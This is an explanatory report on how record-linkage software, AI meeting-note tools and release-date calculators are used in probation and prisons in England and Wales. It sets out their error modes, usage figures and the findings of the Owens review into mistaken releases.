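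One officer praised the new search, saying it "cut down that need to have to read everything." That is the tool's purpose, but with less reading, fewer people will come across a note the search missed. Suppose a practitioner searches Daniel's log for "domestic abuse" before approving his address and finds nothing. She can write that she searched for that term on that day and found no entry, but before writing that he has no history of domestic abuse, she would have to read the assessments and the contacts around any earlier relationship, and ask the police.

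### How linkage software weighs the evidence

Searching a file doesn't help if nobody has linked it to the person. Splink, the Ministry of Justice's linkage software, uses a statistical method set out in the ministry's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*. The method starts with the odds that two records belong to the same person before anyone compares their details. It then multiplies those odds by a factor for each detail, which depends on whether the records agree or differ on it. The factor is the share of record pairs from the same person that show that agreement or difference, divided by the share of pairs from different people that show it.

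Suppose a clerk compares Daniel's prison record with one from probation, and the starting odds are 1 to 10,000. The figures below are invented.

| What the clerk sees | True pairs | False pairs | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname agrees | 90% | 0.1% | 900 |
| Surname differs | 10% | 99.9% | about 0.1 |
| Birth date agrees | 95% | 0.01% | 9,500 |

If both details agree, the odds become 900 × 9,500 ÷ 10,000, or 855 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. If the birth date agrees but the surname differs because Daniel used an alias, the odds are about 0.1 × 9,500 ÷ 10,000, or 0.095 to 1, and the probability falls to about 9% even though both records are his.

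More evidence can strengthen a weak match. Suppose the records also share an old address, which happens in 40% of true pairs and 0.02% of false ones. This multiplies the odds of a match by 2,000, raising the probability from 9% to over 99%.

These percentages assume that each detail is independent evidence. But twins can share a surname, a birth date and an address, so multiplying the three factors greatly overstates the evidence that their records belong to the same person. Placeholder dates can also make the percentages too high. If unrelated records agreed on a birth date 1% of the time because staff often entered 1 January, the 99.9% in the first calculation would drop to about 90%.

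The starting odds also depend on the size of the databases. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* gives 2.2 million records for NOMIS and 2.4 million for Delius, before duplicates are removed. Even if every prison record had exactly one counterpart in probation, only one in 2.4 million possible pairs would be a true match. At those odds, the same agreement on surname and birth date gives a probability of only 78% that the records match. A shared name and birth date may seem conclusive to a clerk comparing two records, but they are much weaker evidence when a computer has picked the pair out of millions.

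### Where the ministry uses Splink

The ministry built Splink because the free packages it tried could not handle tens or hundreds of millions of records. The ministry uses it to refresh linked data for statisticians every week, and court staff use it to find a defendant's probation records before sentencing. In a pilot in Essex, Splink finds the police numbers of people on probation, and the ministry sends these numbers to the police daily to check for new arrests. Another pilot, the Core Person Record, links court, prison and probation records as staff create or update them.

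Matching is usually automatic, but in some uses the software lists possible matches and a staff member chooses. Staff can also record a manual override to stop an error from recurring.

After scoring the pairs, the software groups linked records into clusters, each meant to represent one person. If Daniel's prison record links to a court record, and the court record links to a probation record, all three join the same cluster, even if the prison and probation records have little in common. One false link can therefore merge two people's entire histories. To detect this, the Ministry of Justice (2026) checks in its weekly runs whether clusters have become unexpectedly large.

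Nobody knows Splink's true error rate, because there is no complete list of correct matches to check its results against. The ministry asks people to label sample pairs by hand, but they can't be certain, and their answers vary. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. If clerks misspell the names of one ethnic group more often, Splink will miss more of that group's links. The ministry acknowledges this risk but does not believe Splink makes it worse than earlier methods did.

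### Justice ID and fingerprints

In April 2026 the government announced Justice ID, a single digital identity meant to follow a person from arrest through court and custody and back into the community. The Ministry of Justice's *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors* presents it as part of the response to Dame Lynne Owens's review of mistaken releases. Prisons are to check fingerprints and facial scans at key points, including release. Up to £50 million will go to Justice ID and better data-gathering technology.

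Most of this is not yet in place. The UK government's *Prisons and probation* reports that fingerprint trials began in a small number of prisons in August 2026, and that by September the ministry had completed user research and prototype testing for Justice ID. Data linking has been part of the digital prisoner profile since April. There is little evidence yet on results. In *Prisoners' Release*, Richards (2025) told Parliament that early testing of the Core Person Record pointed to more accurate and timely information, but that the ministry had not evaluated its effect on mistaken releases.

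Fingerprints can establish whether two records belong to the same person, which Splink can only estimate. If Daniel gave his prints under the names Price and Hale, and both sets are available, staff can confirm that both records are his. But many older records may have no prints attached. A fingerprint check also can't establish whether the warrant in Daniel's file is his. If someone attached another man's warrant to his Justice ID, Daniel would pass the check at the gate and the prison would still act on the wrong warrant.

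Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, doubts that the plan will be easy to carry out. In Biometric Update's *UK to deploy biometric ID in prisons after 179 released in error*, he calls the criminal justice system a "cumbersome arrangement of disconnected legacy apparatus". He thinks courts, police, prisons and probation would first have to bring their data together, which is the problem linkage software is meant to solve.

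### False links, missed links and who should confirm them

A false link puts someone else's history in Daniel's file. He may lose his leave because of another man's assault, or a probation officer in the Essex pilot may hear about someone else's arrest as if it were Daniel's. A missed link may lead staff to release him without knowing about a second sentence or a ban on contacting a former partner. Either error can harm both the sentenced person and the public, since a false link can also attach another man's release order to Daniel's file, and a missed link can hide a treatment programme he completed.

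Missed links are harder to notice than false links, which often leave contradictions, such as a probation appointment in Exeter on a day when Daniel was in prison in Leeds. Raising the threshold to avoid false links also creates more missed ones. The ministry offers its analysts linked data at three thresholds and says operational uses usually need tighter thresholds and more manual review. Manual review matters because a tight threshold alone would discard Daniel's alias at 9%.

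Statisticians can accept automatic matches if someone checks samples, since a few wrong links will rarely change an average. Software can also reasonably show a practitioner a possible match if it is clearly labelled as one. But a trained member of staff should confirm the match before anyone uses the linked record to calculate a date, recommend or refuse leave, release someone or start a recall. They should still do this at 99.9%, because among 100,000 pairs of records with the score from the first calculation, more than 100 would belong to two different people, even if all the assumptions held.

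Before a release, staff should also check the weaker candidate matches. At 9%, about one pair in eleven is a true match. A statistician would gain little from checking these pairs, but it may be worth an hour's work if the missing record could contain another sentence.

The person confirming a match needs evidence that the software did not already use. If Splink matched two records on name and birth date, a clerk who only rechecks those details adds no new evidence. She should compare the court's case number and sentence date with the original order, and check whether the periods in custody fit together. A police number helps only if someone obtained it independently of Splink. She can also ask Daniel whether he has used the name Hale, though he may have reasons to deny it. If the documents conflict or he disputes the match, fingerprints are the best evidence available. Until someone resolves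 the doubt, the records should stay separate, with a visible warning that they may belong to the same person.

The clerk should note what she compared, so that a colleague can undo the link if she was wrong. Separating the records does not correct reports that have already quoted them, so the service also has to trace those reports and tell whoever received them.

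## Writing meeting notes and summarising case files

In England and Wales, a language model now drafts many of the entries that probation staff search. Staff record supervision meetings with a program called Justice Transcribe, which drafts a note for them to correct and file. Social workers and doctors use similar tools. Whoever takes over a probation case will rely on the note, and a parole board may too, so an error the officer misses can do harm long afterwards.

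### From the conversation to the filed note

Suppose Daniel Price, the man with records under two surnames, is out of prison on licence and sees his probation officer every two weeks. Before she starts recording, she should tell him that software will write up the meeting, who will see the note and when the service will delete the recording. She can also ask for his consent, but it means little when she can have him recalled to prison. He is better protected if she is willing to switch the recorder off when he wants to talk about his health or family. Even so, he may say less than he would if she never recorded their meetings, and the note won't show what he held back. DWP, the UK's welfare department, is stricter and doesn't let staff record or transcribe conversations with the public unless it has approved an exception.

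Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text, usually by choosing the words that best fit both the sound and the surrounding words. If a door slams over a word, the transcript may contain a plausible guess instead of a gap. The software can easily miss names, drug slang and short words like "not". It can also attribute a sentence to the wrong speaker, so that the officer's question about drinking appears as Daniel's statement.

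These errors will be more common for some people than for others. TechTarget's *AI scribes may miss critical SDOH data*, an article on medical note-taking tools, warns that speech recognition is not always accurate for people with accents. Maxim Topaz, a nursing researcher at Columbia University, says in the article that patients often mention social problems quietly, indirectly or in a second language, or don't put them into words at all. An audio recording also can't capture the smell of alcohol on Daniel.

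Next, a language model condenses the transcript into a note. A forty-minute meeting can run to 5,000 words and the note to 300, so the model leaves out most of what was said. It may omit the reason for a missed appointment, or change "I'm thinking of applying" to "he has applied". If the note follows a template with a heading for risk, the model may write something under it even though nobody discussed risk.

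The officer then corrects the draft, though automation bias makes it tempting to approve fluent text after a glance. Once she files the note in Delius, it looks like one she typed herself. Mondaq's *AI Transcription*, a legal commentary, suggests automatically labelling raw output as an AI-generated draft. After she checks the note, the label should change to show who checked it and when, so later readers know how it was written.

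The last step is to delete the recording. Under SCRA's *Beam Notes* (2026), for example, a privacy notice from the body that brings cases to Scotland's children's hearings, the audio and transcript of an interview are deleted after a calendar week. SCRA keeps the statement until the child turns 19. If the statement is going to court, the person who gave it reviews and signs it beforehand.

That signature makes early deletion tolerable. Without it, a one-week limit would destroy the best proof of an error before Daniel's next appointment. Keeping every recording for years would preserve that proof but create an enormous archive of private conversations. A reasonable compromise is to keep the recording until Daniel has had a chance to see the note, and longer if he disputes it.

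### How a missing "not" reaches the parole board

Daniel's licence forbids him to contact Kelly, his former partner. The wording below is invented.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| What Daniel says in March | "I'm not seeing Kelly. I was going to ring her about my post, but I left it." |
| Transcript | "I'm seeing Kelly. I was going to ring her about my post, but I left it." |
| Draft note, which the officer approves | "Daniel is seeing his former partner. This raises concerns about her safety." |
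| Release report in November | "Resumed contact with his former partner soon after release, raising concerns about her safety. He now denies this." |

In September Daniel misses several appointments and goes back to prison. An officer who has never met him writes the report for the Parole Board. She searches the log for contact with Kelly and finds the March note.

The speech recogniser dropped a word, and the language model then added a judgement that nobody at the meeting had made. The second error is harder for a later reader to doubt because it sounds like an officer's professional opinion. Daniel's denial, which is true, now makes him look dishonest. If next year's report quotes this one, the file will contain three documents that agree because of one lost word. Mondaq's commentary describes the same problem in business meetings, where an AI-generated record may be the only one left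 when a dispute starts months or years later.

An officer who had heard Daniel admit to breaking his licence would have asked him about it, warned him or reported it, but the note records none of these. When a note includes a statement that should have led to action but records no action, that is a good reason to check the recording while it still exists.

Errors can also favour the person. If Daniel says he has almost finished his alcohol course and the note leaves out "almost", the board may wrongly believe he has completed the treatment and release him.

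### Justice Transcribe in use

The Ministry of Justice and HM Prison and Probation Service developed the tool and piloted it in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales in 2025. The ministry's *Speech AI* page reports a 75% reduction in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5. It does not give the number of staff or the method used to measure the time.

The page also quotes a pleased officer who had ten appointments in one day and, for the first time, finished all the notes before going home at eight in the evening. But an officer who checks ten drafts at the end of such a day may struggle to remember who said what, and the ministry gives no figures on how many errors officers caught.

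The national rollout took place in February and March 2026. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, the tool has reached over 12,000 probation officers. That number must include staff below the fully qualified grade, which had only 5,636 full-time equivalents in March 2025. The ministry is also piloting a version in the courts that drafts notes of interviews for pre-sentence reports.

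The usage figures are the most reliable part of the evidence because the software counts the meetings automatically. They come from the explorer and three releases of the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026). The daily averages below are calculated from the rounded totals, starting on 7 October 2025, and include weekends.

| Counted up to | Meetings summarised | Average per day since the previous count |
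|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | over 150,000 | about 1,200 |
| 2 June 2026 | over 800,000 | about 5,900 |
| 29 July 2026 | over 1.2 million | about 7,000 |
| 14 September 2026 | over 1.5 million | about 6,400 |

At the latest rate, each of the 12,000 officers summarises fewer than four meetings a week on average. Either many officers rarely use the tool or most use it for only some of their meetings. The counts also include drafts that an officer may have rewritten completely.

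Staff seem to like it. In its June release, the Ministry of Justice reports over 63,000 ratings submitted through the application, averaging 4.7 out of 5. However, at most about one meeting in thirteen was rated, and the ministry warns that voluntary ratings may not represent all users. Officers may also give high ratings to notes containing errors they missed.

### The forecast of 450,000 hours

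The ministry estimates that the tool will save around 450,000 hours of staff time a year. It modelled this figure from assumptions about how many staff use the tool, how many meetings they hold and how much time each note saves, and describes it as "not a measure of observed time saved".

A separate, smaller set of figures comes from multiplying the number of meetings so far by ten minutes, which gives 25,000 hours for the first 150,000 meetings and 200,000 hours for 1.2 million. The Ministry of Justice calls the ten minutes a "broad operational assumption" that takes no account of the type of meeting or the quality of the summary. These caveats are often omitted. Quoted in the ministry's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI*, David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, presents the estimate as a measured saving when he credits the trials with "saving 25,000 hours".

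The forecast that the tool will save 450,000 hours a year is roughly consistent with current use and the assumption that it saves ten minutes per meeting, but nobody has published a measurement that supports the ten minutes. Staff summarised about 300,000 meetings in the 47 days between 29 July and 14 September. At that pace, they would summarise about 2.3 million in a year, and the tool would have to save about 12 minutes on each to meet the forecast. At the slightly faster pace of June and July, it would have to save between 10 and 11 minutes.

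The assumption may also leave out the time officers spend correcting drafts. None of the three data releases mentions correction time, so it is unclear whether the ministry deducted it. If it did not, and a careful check takes four minutes, the real saving would be six minutes a meeting, or about 230,000 hours a year, half the forecast. Ignoring correction time would also give managers a bad incentive, because officers who barely read their drafts would appear to be the most productive. The ministry could measure the real saving by timing a sample of officers from the end of a meeting to the filing of the note, with and without the tool.

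Saving even the full 450,000 hours would be worthwhile, but it would not solve the probation service's workload and staffing problems. Spread over 12,000 officers, it comes to about 37 hours each a year, or roughly 45 minutes a week. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, the tool would free 2.3% of their time, while the service's target is to cut workloads by 25%. The total saving is equivalent to about 280 posts, and the service expected to be 3,150 short.

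### What the auditors wrote about it

The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, published on 14 October 2026, is a case study of how the ministry developed, tested and introduced Justice Transcribe. It is the first in a series and is intended as a practical example for other public bodies. It sets out five steps, from spotting an opportunity to making the tool part of normal work, and stresses involving frontline staff and testing before a wider rollout.

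Probation staff reported that the AI transcription tool helps them spend less time writing notes, write better ones and engage better with the people they supervise because they aren't busy writing. The National Audit Office's press release *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* first attributes these benefits to staff reports, but a few paragraphs later states them as facts. It is safer to quote them as staff reports. Officers can judge whether they felt less distracted, but they are poorly placed to judge whether their notes are more accurate, since they don't know about the errors they missed.

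The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that AI tools were driving the early release of prisoners in England and Wales, and that according to the auditors Justice Transcribe was "speeding up probation service decisions" in that process. The auditors wrote in their announcement that the tool "makes more time available for activities that directly contribute to public protection and rehabilitation", and did not mention early release or faster decisions. Scottish Legal News' *England* covers the same case study without any claim about release.

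The newspaper's claim is also odd because the tool writes up meetings with people on probation and has no role in deciding who leaves prison. An officer might use the time she saves to prepare someone's release, but she might equally use it for another supervision meeting. In *Government must actively manage plan to boost weak probation service performance*, an earlier statement on the service's wider reforms, the National Audit Office asked the ministry to monitor how changes affect "the level and depth of probation supervision". That data would show how officers use the saved hours.

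### How often the notes are wrong

Nobody appears to have published an independent error rate for AI notes in probation. By the time of the explorer's September figure, staff had used Justice Transcribe for 1.5 million meetings, but the Ministry of Justice's official transparency record for it was still in progress. More is likely to come out about how the software performs in court than in probation, because the ministry has announced a study of whether it can meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts. A low error rate there would be encouraging, but it would cover only transcription, and most of what went wrong in Daniel's note after the lost word happened in the summary.

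The closest evidence comes from social work, where practitioners also write about people's lives for readers who have power over those people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a commentary by CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Many interviewees were enthusiastic and said they saved time.

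The social workers differed widely on how reliable the tools were and what human checking meant. Rowley's *Scribe and Prejudice*, written for the Probation Institute, sees "many resonances with probation" and quotes the finding that some social workers had seen misrepresentations that could lead directly to harm, while others knew little about the risks. The social workers assumed full responsibility for the notes and could face "professional or legal repercussions" for mistakes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. Meanwhile, Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the institute found their employers' evaluations "limited and light-touch".

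Interviews can show that serious errors happen, but not how often, and thirty-nine people cannot represent the whole profession. Interviews are, however, good at showing that checking is uneven, which undermines the assumption that a human check makes every note equally safe. Lawyers have also started to worry about the consequences. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of the tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents" and poses significant risks for family justice.

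In medicine, too, the patient representative body Healthwatch England found AI scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). The evidence on whether such tools improve efficiency or accuracy is mixed, according to researchers writing in *The Lancet*, cited in Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies*.

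People also write bad notes. In a home-nursing study, Topaz and colleagues found that 50.5% of the problems patients discussed during a visit were missing from the record. An officer typing from memory will likewise forget things that a recorder would have caught. A fair test would therefore compare AI notes with officers' own notes, using the recording as the standard for both. The University of Oxford is planning a study like this for family doctors, in which groups of doctors and patients will compare both kinds of note with the recordings. Probation could do the same, as long as the service keeps some recordings long enough for the comparison and includes people under supervision among the reviewers.

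### Summaries of a whole file and the GigaChat test

A language model can also summarise a case file before a release hearing. All Ministry of Justice staff can use Copilot Chat, a general assistant that the ministry offers for summarising and other tasks. A file summary is harder for an officer to check than a note of a meeting she attended, since she often asks for a summary because she hasn't read the file.

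Popova (2025), in *Применение технологии искусственного интеллекта для оценки исправления осужденных при досрочном освобождении*, tested whether a language model could assess prisoners for early release. Popova, a professor of criminal law in Moscow, used GigaChat, a Russian chatbot made by Sber. Russian courts must consider each prisoner individually, looking mainly at behaviour but also at character and attitude to work and study.

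Popova gave the chatbot descriptions of anonymised court rulings, sampled at random from a legal database, and asked it to analyse whether parole was possible. The factors it listed in favour of release included a clean disciplinary record, commendations from the prison, work, education, an admission of guilt and continued social ties. The factors it listed against release were unstable behaviour and a lack of commendations, which it described as a possible sign that the prisoner had made too little effort.

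GigaChat gave no definite answer on whether to release the prisoner. It wrote that his behaviour met the legal requirements for *considering* parole, that the court would probably grant it if convinced he had reformed and posed no danger, and that the court would make the final decision. Popova concludes that a language model can organise the factors for a judge but cannot take responsibility for the decision.

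The conclusion is sensible, but the test supports it only weakly. Popova doesn't say how many rulings she used, and doesn't compare the chatbot's lists with the courts' reasons or outcomes. A published ruling is much easier to sort than a prisoner's file, because a judge has already picked out the relevant facts. A chatbot's refusal to decide also depends on its training and the wording of the question, so a different model, or the same one with a more insistent user, might well produce a verdict.

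GigaChat's answer was also less neutral than it looks. A tired judge could easily read "the court will probably grant it" as a recommendation. Counting missing commendations against the prisoner is doubtful, since the prison may not have recorded them, or may rarely give any. Sorting facts into "for" and "against" is already part of the judgement. For a release report, it would be safer to ask the tool for a dated list of events with their sources and leave the sorting to the officer.

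### A routine for checking a note

The officer who held the meeting should do this on the same day, while the recording still exists.

1. Before opening the draft, write down the few things that mattered in the meeting: what has changed, what you agreed and anything that worried you.
2. Compare the draft with your list and add what is missing.
3. Check every negative, name, date and number, and who said what. Make sure that plans have not become facts.
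4. Delete any opinion about risk, attitude or honesty that you did not form yourself. If you have an assessment to make, write it in your own words under a separate heading, with your reasons.
5. Listen again to the relevant part of the recording for any statement that could support a recall, a refusal of release or a decision to relax the conditions.
6. Read those statements to the person at the end of the meeting or at the next one, and record any disagreement.
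7. File the note with a label showing that software drafted it and that you checked it. Make sure nobody deletes the recording while a dispute is open.

Most notes will need only the first four steps and the label. If Daniel's officer had listened again to the sentence about Kelly, she would have heard the "not" within a minute. Managers have to leave time for these checks in the workload and deduct it from any saving they report.

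### A routine for checking a file summary

An officer checking an AI summary of a case file should first compare the list of documents the tool received with the file's index, because a summary of an incomplete file can mislead the judge even if every sentence is accurate. Scanned letters, recent entries and a second record under another surname are most likely to be missing.

Every statement in the summary should carry the name and date of its source document. The officer traces each statement that could affect the decision back to the earliest record. If the summary cites the November report for Daniel's contact with Kelly, she needs to find the March note it relied on, and should count the two as one piece of evidence. She also checks whether the original was an observation, an allegation or a court finding, because summaries easily blur these differences.

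The officer also has to read some documents in full, whatever the summary contains, to catch omissions. These should include the judgment, the latest full assessment, any incident reports and everything the sentenced person or their lawyer has submitted. She should then search the file for information that would change her understanding of the case, such as a withdrawn allegation, a completed course or a later correction.

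If she has no time for this, she can still use the summary to find her way around the file. But she shouldn't copy it into a report to a judge or parole board, who will assume that someone has read the documents behind it.

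## Calculating sentences and release dates

A release date is either right or wrong, and ordinary software is good at the arithmetic needed to calculate it. But many of the mistakes that have let people out of prison too early in England and Wales began before the calculation, for example when nobody opened an order or someone recorded a sentence under another name.

### What the calculation needs

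*Independent Review into Releases in Error* (Owens, 2026) describes how courts and prisons share the work of calculating release dates. Dame Lynne Owens, a former deputy commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, carried out the review for the government. The judge decides how long each sentence is and whether the sentences run at the same time (concurrently) or one after another (consecutively). Court staff deduct any qualifying days the person spent on bail under a curfew and send the prison a warrant. The prison's Offender Management Unit then works out the release date, often by hand.

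To calculate a release date, the unit needs the length and start date of every sentence, how the sentences combine, and the number of days the person spent in prison on remand, before being sentenced. It also needs to know what share of the sentence the law requires him to serve in prison, whether his offence rules out earlier release, and whether he has received extra days for breaking prison rules.

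The way prison terms combine can greatly change the total sentence, as in the case of Hadush Kebatu, whose mistaken release in October 2025 led to the review. He received terms of two, eight, four and eight months for sexual offences. One of the eight-month terms was consecutive to the four-month term and the other two were concurrent, for a total of twelve months. The total would have been 22 months if all four terms were consecutive, and eight if all were concurrent.

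Calendar months also complicate the calculation because they vary in length. A six-month sentence lasts 181 days if it starts on 1 February 2027 and 184 if it starts on 1 July. Owens recommends that the ministry and the judiciary consider setting standard lengths for months and years, or having judges announce the release date in court.

### Release points under the Sentencing Act 2026

Most prisoners with a fixed term are serving a standard determinate sentence, and the Act changes the release point for many of them. The table is based on the Prison Reform Trust's *The Sentencing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for prisoners last updated in September.

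| Type of sentence | Earlier release point | Release point under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Most standard determinate sentences | 40% or half | One third |
| Standard determinate sentences for serious sexual or violent offences | Two thirds | Half |
| Standard determinate sentences for offences on the exclusion list | Depends on the offence | No change |
| Extended determinate sentences, and section 250 sentences for people convicted under 18 | Separate rules | No change |

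Prisoners can lose part of the benefit of an earlier release point by breaking prison rules. Since 2 September 2026 an independent adjudicator has been able to add up to 84 days per incident, twice the previous maximum, with no cap on the total. Early release on a home detention curfew is no longer routinely available to adults, so some people will leave later than they expected even though their release point is now earlier.

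The new points take effect in ten stages, by sentence length. The first stage, for sentences under 575 days, began on 1 October 2026. The stage for sentences of 883 to 1,162 days began on 10 November, and the last, for the longest sentences, begins on 8 June 2027. Anyone who has already served a third of their sentence when their stage begins leaves prison that day.

The government changed the rules twice in August, while staff were preparing for the first releases. On 4 August it excluded rape, serious child sex offences and grooming, and moved the start from 2 September to 1 October. On 30 August it added manslaughter, causing death by drunk or dangerous driving, and historic child sex offences to the exclusions. The government's *Sentencing Bill progression measures factsheet* says that the new model "simplifies sentence administration". It may do so once all ten stages are complete, but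 until then staff need to know the offence, the sentence length and the date to tell which rule applies.

### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, Aaron receives a 900-day sentence on 4 January 2027 for an offence with release after one third of the sentence. He must serve 300 days. He has already spent 60 days on remand, which leaves 240. Counting the day of sentence as the first day, his release date is 31 August.

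Two weeks later another court gives Aaron 90 days for an older theft, to be served consecutively. His total is now 990 days, of which he must serve a third, or 330 days. He has already spent 60 days on remand, so he has 270 left and should be released on 30 September. If a clerk reads the new sentence as concurrent, the 90 days run within the original 900 and add nothing, so Aaron is released on 31 August, 30 days early. The reverse mistake, reading a concurrent sentence as consecutive, would keep someone in prison 30 days too long.

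A calculator would prevent some of the possible errors in Aaron's case and faithfully reproduce others.

| Mistake | Effect | With a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk divides or counts days wrongly | Too early or too late | The mistake disappears |
| The clerk enters the 90 days as concurrent | 30 days early | The program repeats it |
| The second order never reaches the clerk | 30 days early | The program repeats it |
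| The clerk credits the 60 remand days to both sentences | 60 days early | The program can stop it, if it rejects periods counted twice |
| The program's rules omit an exclusion | Early for everyone with that offence | The program repeats it in every prison |

Owens found real cases of several of these. At Humber prison, staff searching a mailbox after another mistaken release discovered a warrant for a consecutive 45-day term that nobody had acted on. The man it concerned had already left. In another case, the unit overlooked a four-month sentence when calculating the release date of a man serving seven years for robbery and other offences. It therefore credited him with too much time on remand, and he was unlawfully free for 174 days, during which he committed a firearms offence.

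The last row of the table closely resembles a case from September 2024. An emergency scheme, SDS40, had just cut the release point for many prisoners from 50% to 40% of their sentence. It was meant to exclude people who had breached a restraining order, but the exclusion missed 38 of them because they were in prison under an offence that Parliament had since repealed. Prisons released all 38, and the government had to amend the law. A calculator programmed with the rule as written would also have given them early release dates, and testing it against that rule would not have revealed the problem. To find such a gap, testers need real convictions, including some under old statutes. This is more pressing with the August 2026 exclusions, because historic offences are the most likely to fall under repealed laws.

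### What the calculator can and cannot do

The prison service introduced a rule-based calculator, the Calculate Release Dates Service, in 2024. Officials told Owens that it had replaced 45% of the calculations staff used to do on paper, and that it could not handle the sentences of roughly 1.5% of prisoners. *Releases in Error* (2026), the Ministry of Justice's response to her review, instead says the service covers 98.5% of sentence *types*. The two measures could differ widely if the types it cannot handle are very common or very rare.

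Officials also gave its accuracy as 99.996%, but they based that figure on reported bugs, so it excludes wrong inputs and any bugs nobody noticed. If a clerk mistakenly enters Aaron's 90 days as concurrent, the program correctly calculates 31 August from that input, and the accuracy figure stays the same.

A check that officials made at Owens's urging is a better guide to the whole process. They drew 386 releases at random from the first halves of 2024 and 2025, none of them a known error, and checked each by hand. Two people had left early, by two and five days. Another 14 had been held unlawfully past their release dates, half of them for a single day and one for 12 days. So about 4% left on the wrong day, compared with an error rate of 0.004% claimed for the calculator. The two figures measure different things, and staff had worked out many of the sampled dates by hand, but the gap shows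 that accurate arithmetic is weak evidence that people leave on time.

The check was rough because the sample was small and did not concentrate on complicated sentences, where errors are more likely. Officials had also replaced four known errors that appeared in the first draw, and the Office for National Statistics thought it very unlikely that a random sample would contain so many. Owens concluded that the true rate of mistaken releases could exceed 1%, although the ministry thought it was probably lower.

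When Owens did her review, staff were still doing paper calculations alongside the service. She called the service a step in the right direction but had seen no persuasive evidence that it was reducing errors, because it relies on what staff type into NOMIS, the prison database.

### Where a language model could help

A language model can work with documents that a calculator can't use. Aaron's second order might read "90 days, to follow the term imposed on 4 January", in a scanned letter with a misspelt surname. A model could extract the length and the date, and record the term as consecutive, without anyone retyping the order. It could also place the 90 days after the wrong sentence, or count a total in the letter as an extra term. It might give a different answer if it processed the same letter again.

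The calculator is easier to trust because its errors are consistent. Once someone corrects a wrong rule, it stays corrected, and anyone can follow the steps from the inputs to the date. A model that reads 500 orders correctly may still misread the next one, so a person still needs to check each order even if the model tested well.

It makes sense for the model to extract the sentence details, a person to check them against the court order, and the calculator to work out the dates. For Aaron, the model would fill in a short form with the sentence length, start date, offence and remand period, and quote the words it relied on beside each entry. If the order does not state how the sentences combine, the model should leave that field blank. The calculator would accept only entries a clerk has confirmed.

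The clerk should read the order before she looks at the form. The calculator can help her decide what to check most carefully. It could work out Aaron's release date with the 90 days as consecutive and as concurrent, and show her that the two dates are 30 days apart. If the order's wording leaves any doubt, she should ring the court.

Careful reading won't reveal an order that is missing from the file, so the clerk also needs a list of the person's court hearings from the court's own system to check that she has an outcome for each.

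A direct link between courts and prisons would make much of this extraction unnecessary. In its response, the government promises one within two years, with court data entered directly into the correct prison record. That would end the retyping, but it would also send the court's own mistakes to the prison faster. In March 2025, for example, a judge at Bexleyheath activated a 20-week prison sentence but the clerk recorded a non-custodial outcome, an error the link would have passed on. The man left the court that day and was unlawfully free for 255 days.

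### How errors rose, and what Owens blamed

HMPPS (2025), the prison and probation agency for England and Wales, counted 262 releases in error in the year to March 2025, 233 from prisons and 29 from courts. The total was up 128% from 115 the year before, and the rise was probably steeper because the 115 already included 28 cases reported late. The agency linked the rise to the number of rule changes staff had to apply, and partly to the repealed offence.

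On 24 October 2025, Chelmsford prison released Kebatu when an escort should have taken him to an immigration removal centre before his deportation. His sentence calculation was not the problem, so a better calculator would not have kept him in custody.

The government's response nevertheless focused heavily on calculation. The House of Commons Library's *Prisoners released in error* reports a promise of up to £10 million over six months for AI tools that would help staff "accurately calculate sentences". That November, James Timpson, the prisons minister, told the House of Lords about a trial at Wandsworth prison in London, according to an Arabic report by elbalad.news relaying the Guardian. AI chatbots would read paperwork, check aliases and merge databases to calculate sentences and release dates, work that inexperienced staff were doing with paper and calculators.

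A few months later, Owens found narrower tools in development. A "smart inbox" sends court warrants to the right prison, and in its first full week of testing at Wandsworth it identified 15 misdirected warrants a day. An alias checker looks for duplicate records and misspelt names, and a chatbot answers staff questions about sentencing policy. None of them calculates a release date. These tools improve on the original idea because misdirected warrants are common and a person can easily check which prison a warrant belongs to.

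The chatbot is the least convincing of the three. Sentence experts have evaluated it, and its developers were still working on its accuracy. Owens thought the ministry should concentrate on reducing miscalculations before giving busy staff "yet more advice". A chatbot would also need updating on the day a rule changes. For example, a correct answer about manslaughter could have become wrong between 4 and 30 August 2026.

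Owens submitted her review in February 2026 and the government published it in April. The mistakes she studied, which she did not blame on lazy staff, fell into four overlapping types: miscalculated sentences, missed information, wrongly recorded court outcomes and mistaken identity. In one mistaken-identity case, a prison released a father on his son's bail papers because the two had the same name and case number and nobody noticed that their dates of birth differed.

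Her main explanation was that courts and prisons use disconnected systems and work different hours. Courts often send documents at about 4.30 pm or later, but Offender Management Units typically stop checking their inboxes at 5 pm. At Hull prison, the courts inbox received more than 60 emails in two hours. Between March 2023 and November 2025, the units also had to apply 20 changes in law or policy intended to relieve overcrowding.

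They did this without enough trained people. In November 2025 the units had 153 senior case administrators against a target of 232, and only about 70% of all case administrators had completed the sentence calculation course. Prison managers had little formal reason to prioritise the problem, since releases in error counted for 0% of a prison's performance rating. A 2021 review had already made 26 recommendations, and Owens found that many of the concerns behind them remained.

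The government accepted all 33 of her recommendations in principle and announced up to £82 million in funding. According to the Ministry of Justice, £20 million goes to digitising the paperwork behind sentence calculations, including a smart inbox in every reception prison, and £4 million to automating the calculations themselves. £8 million pays for manual checks by 165 extra court staff. Most of the rest is for data and Justice ID.

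### Did AI bring the number down?

HMPPS (2026) recorded 192 errors in the year to March 2026, 26% fewer than the 258 recorded for the previous year at the same stage (revised from 262). Staff later found another 54 cases from that earlier year, which raised its total to 312. The 192 will probably rise too, because some errors come to light only when the person returns to custody.

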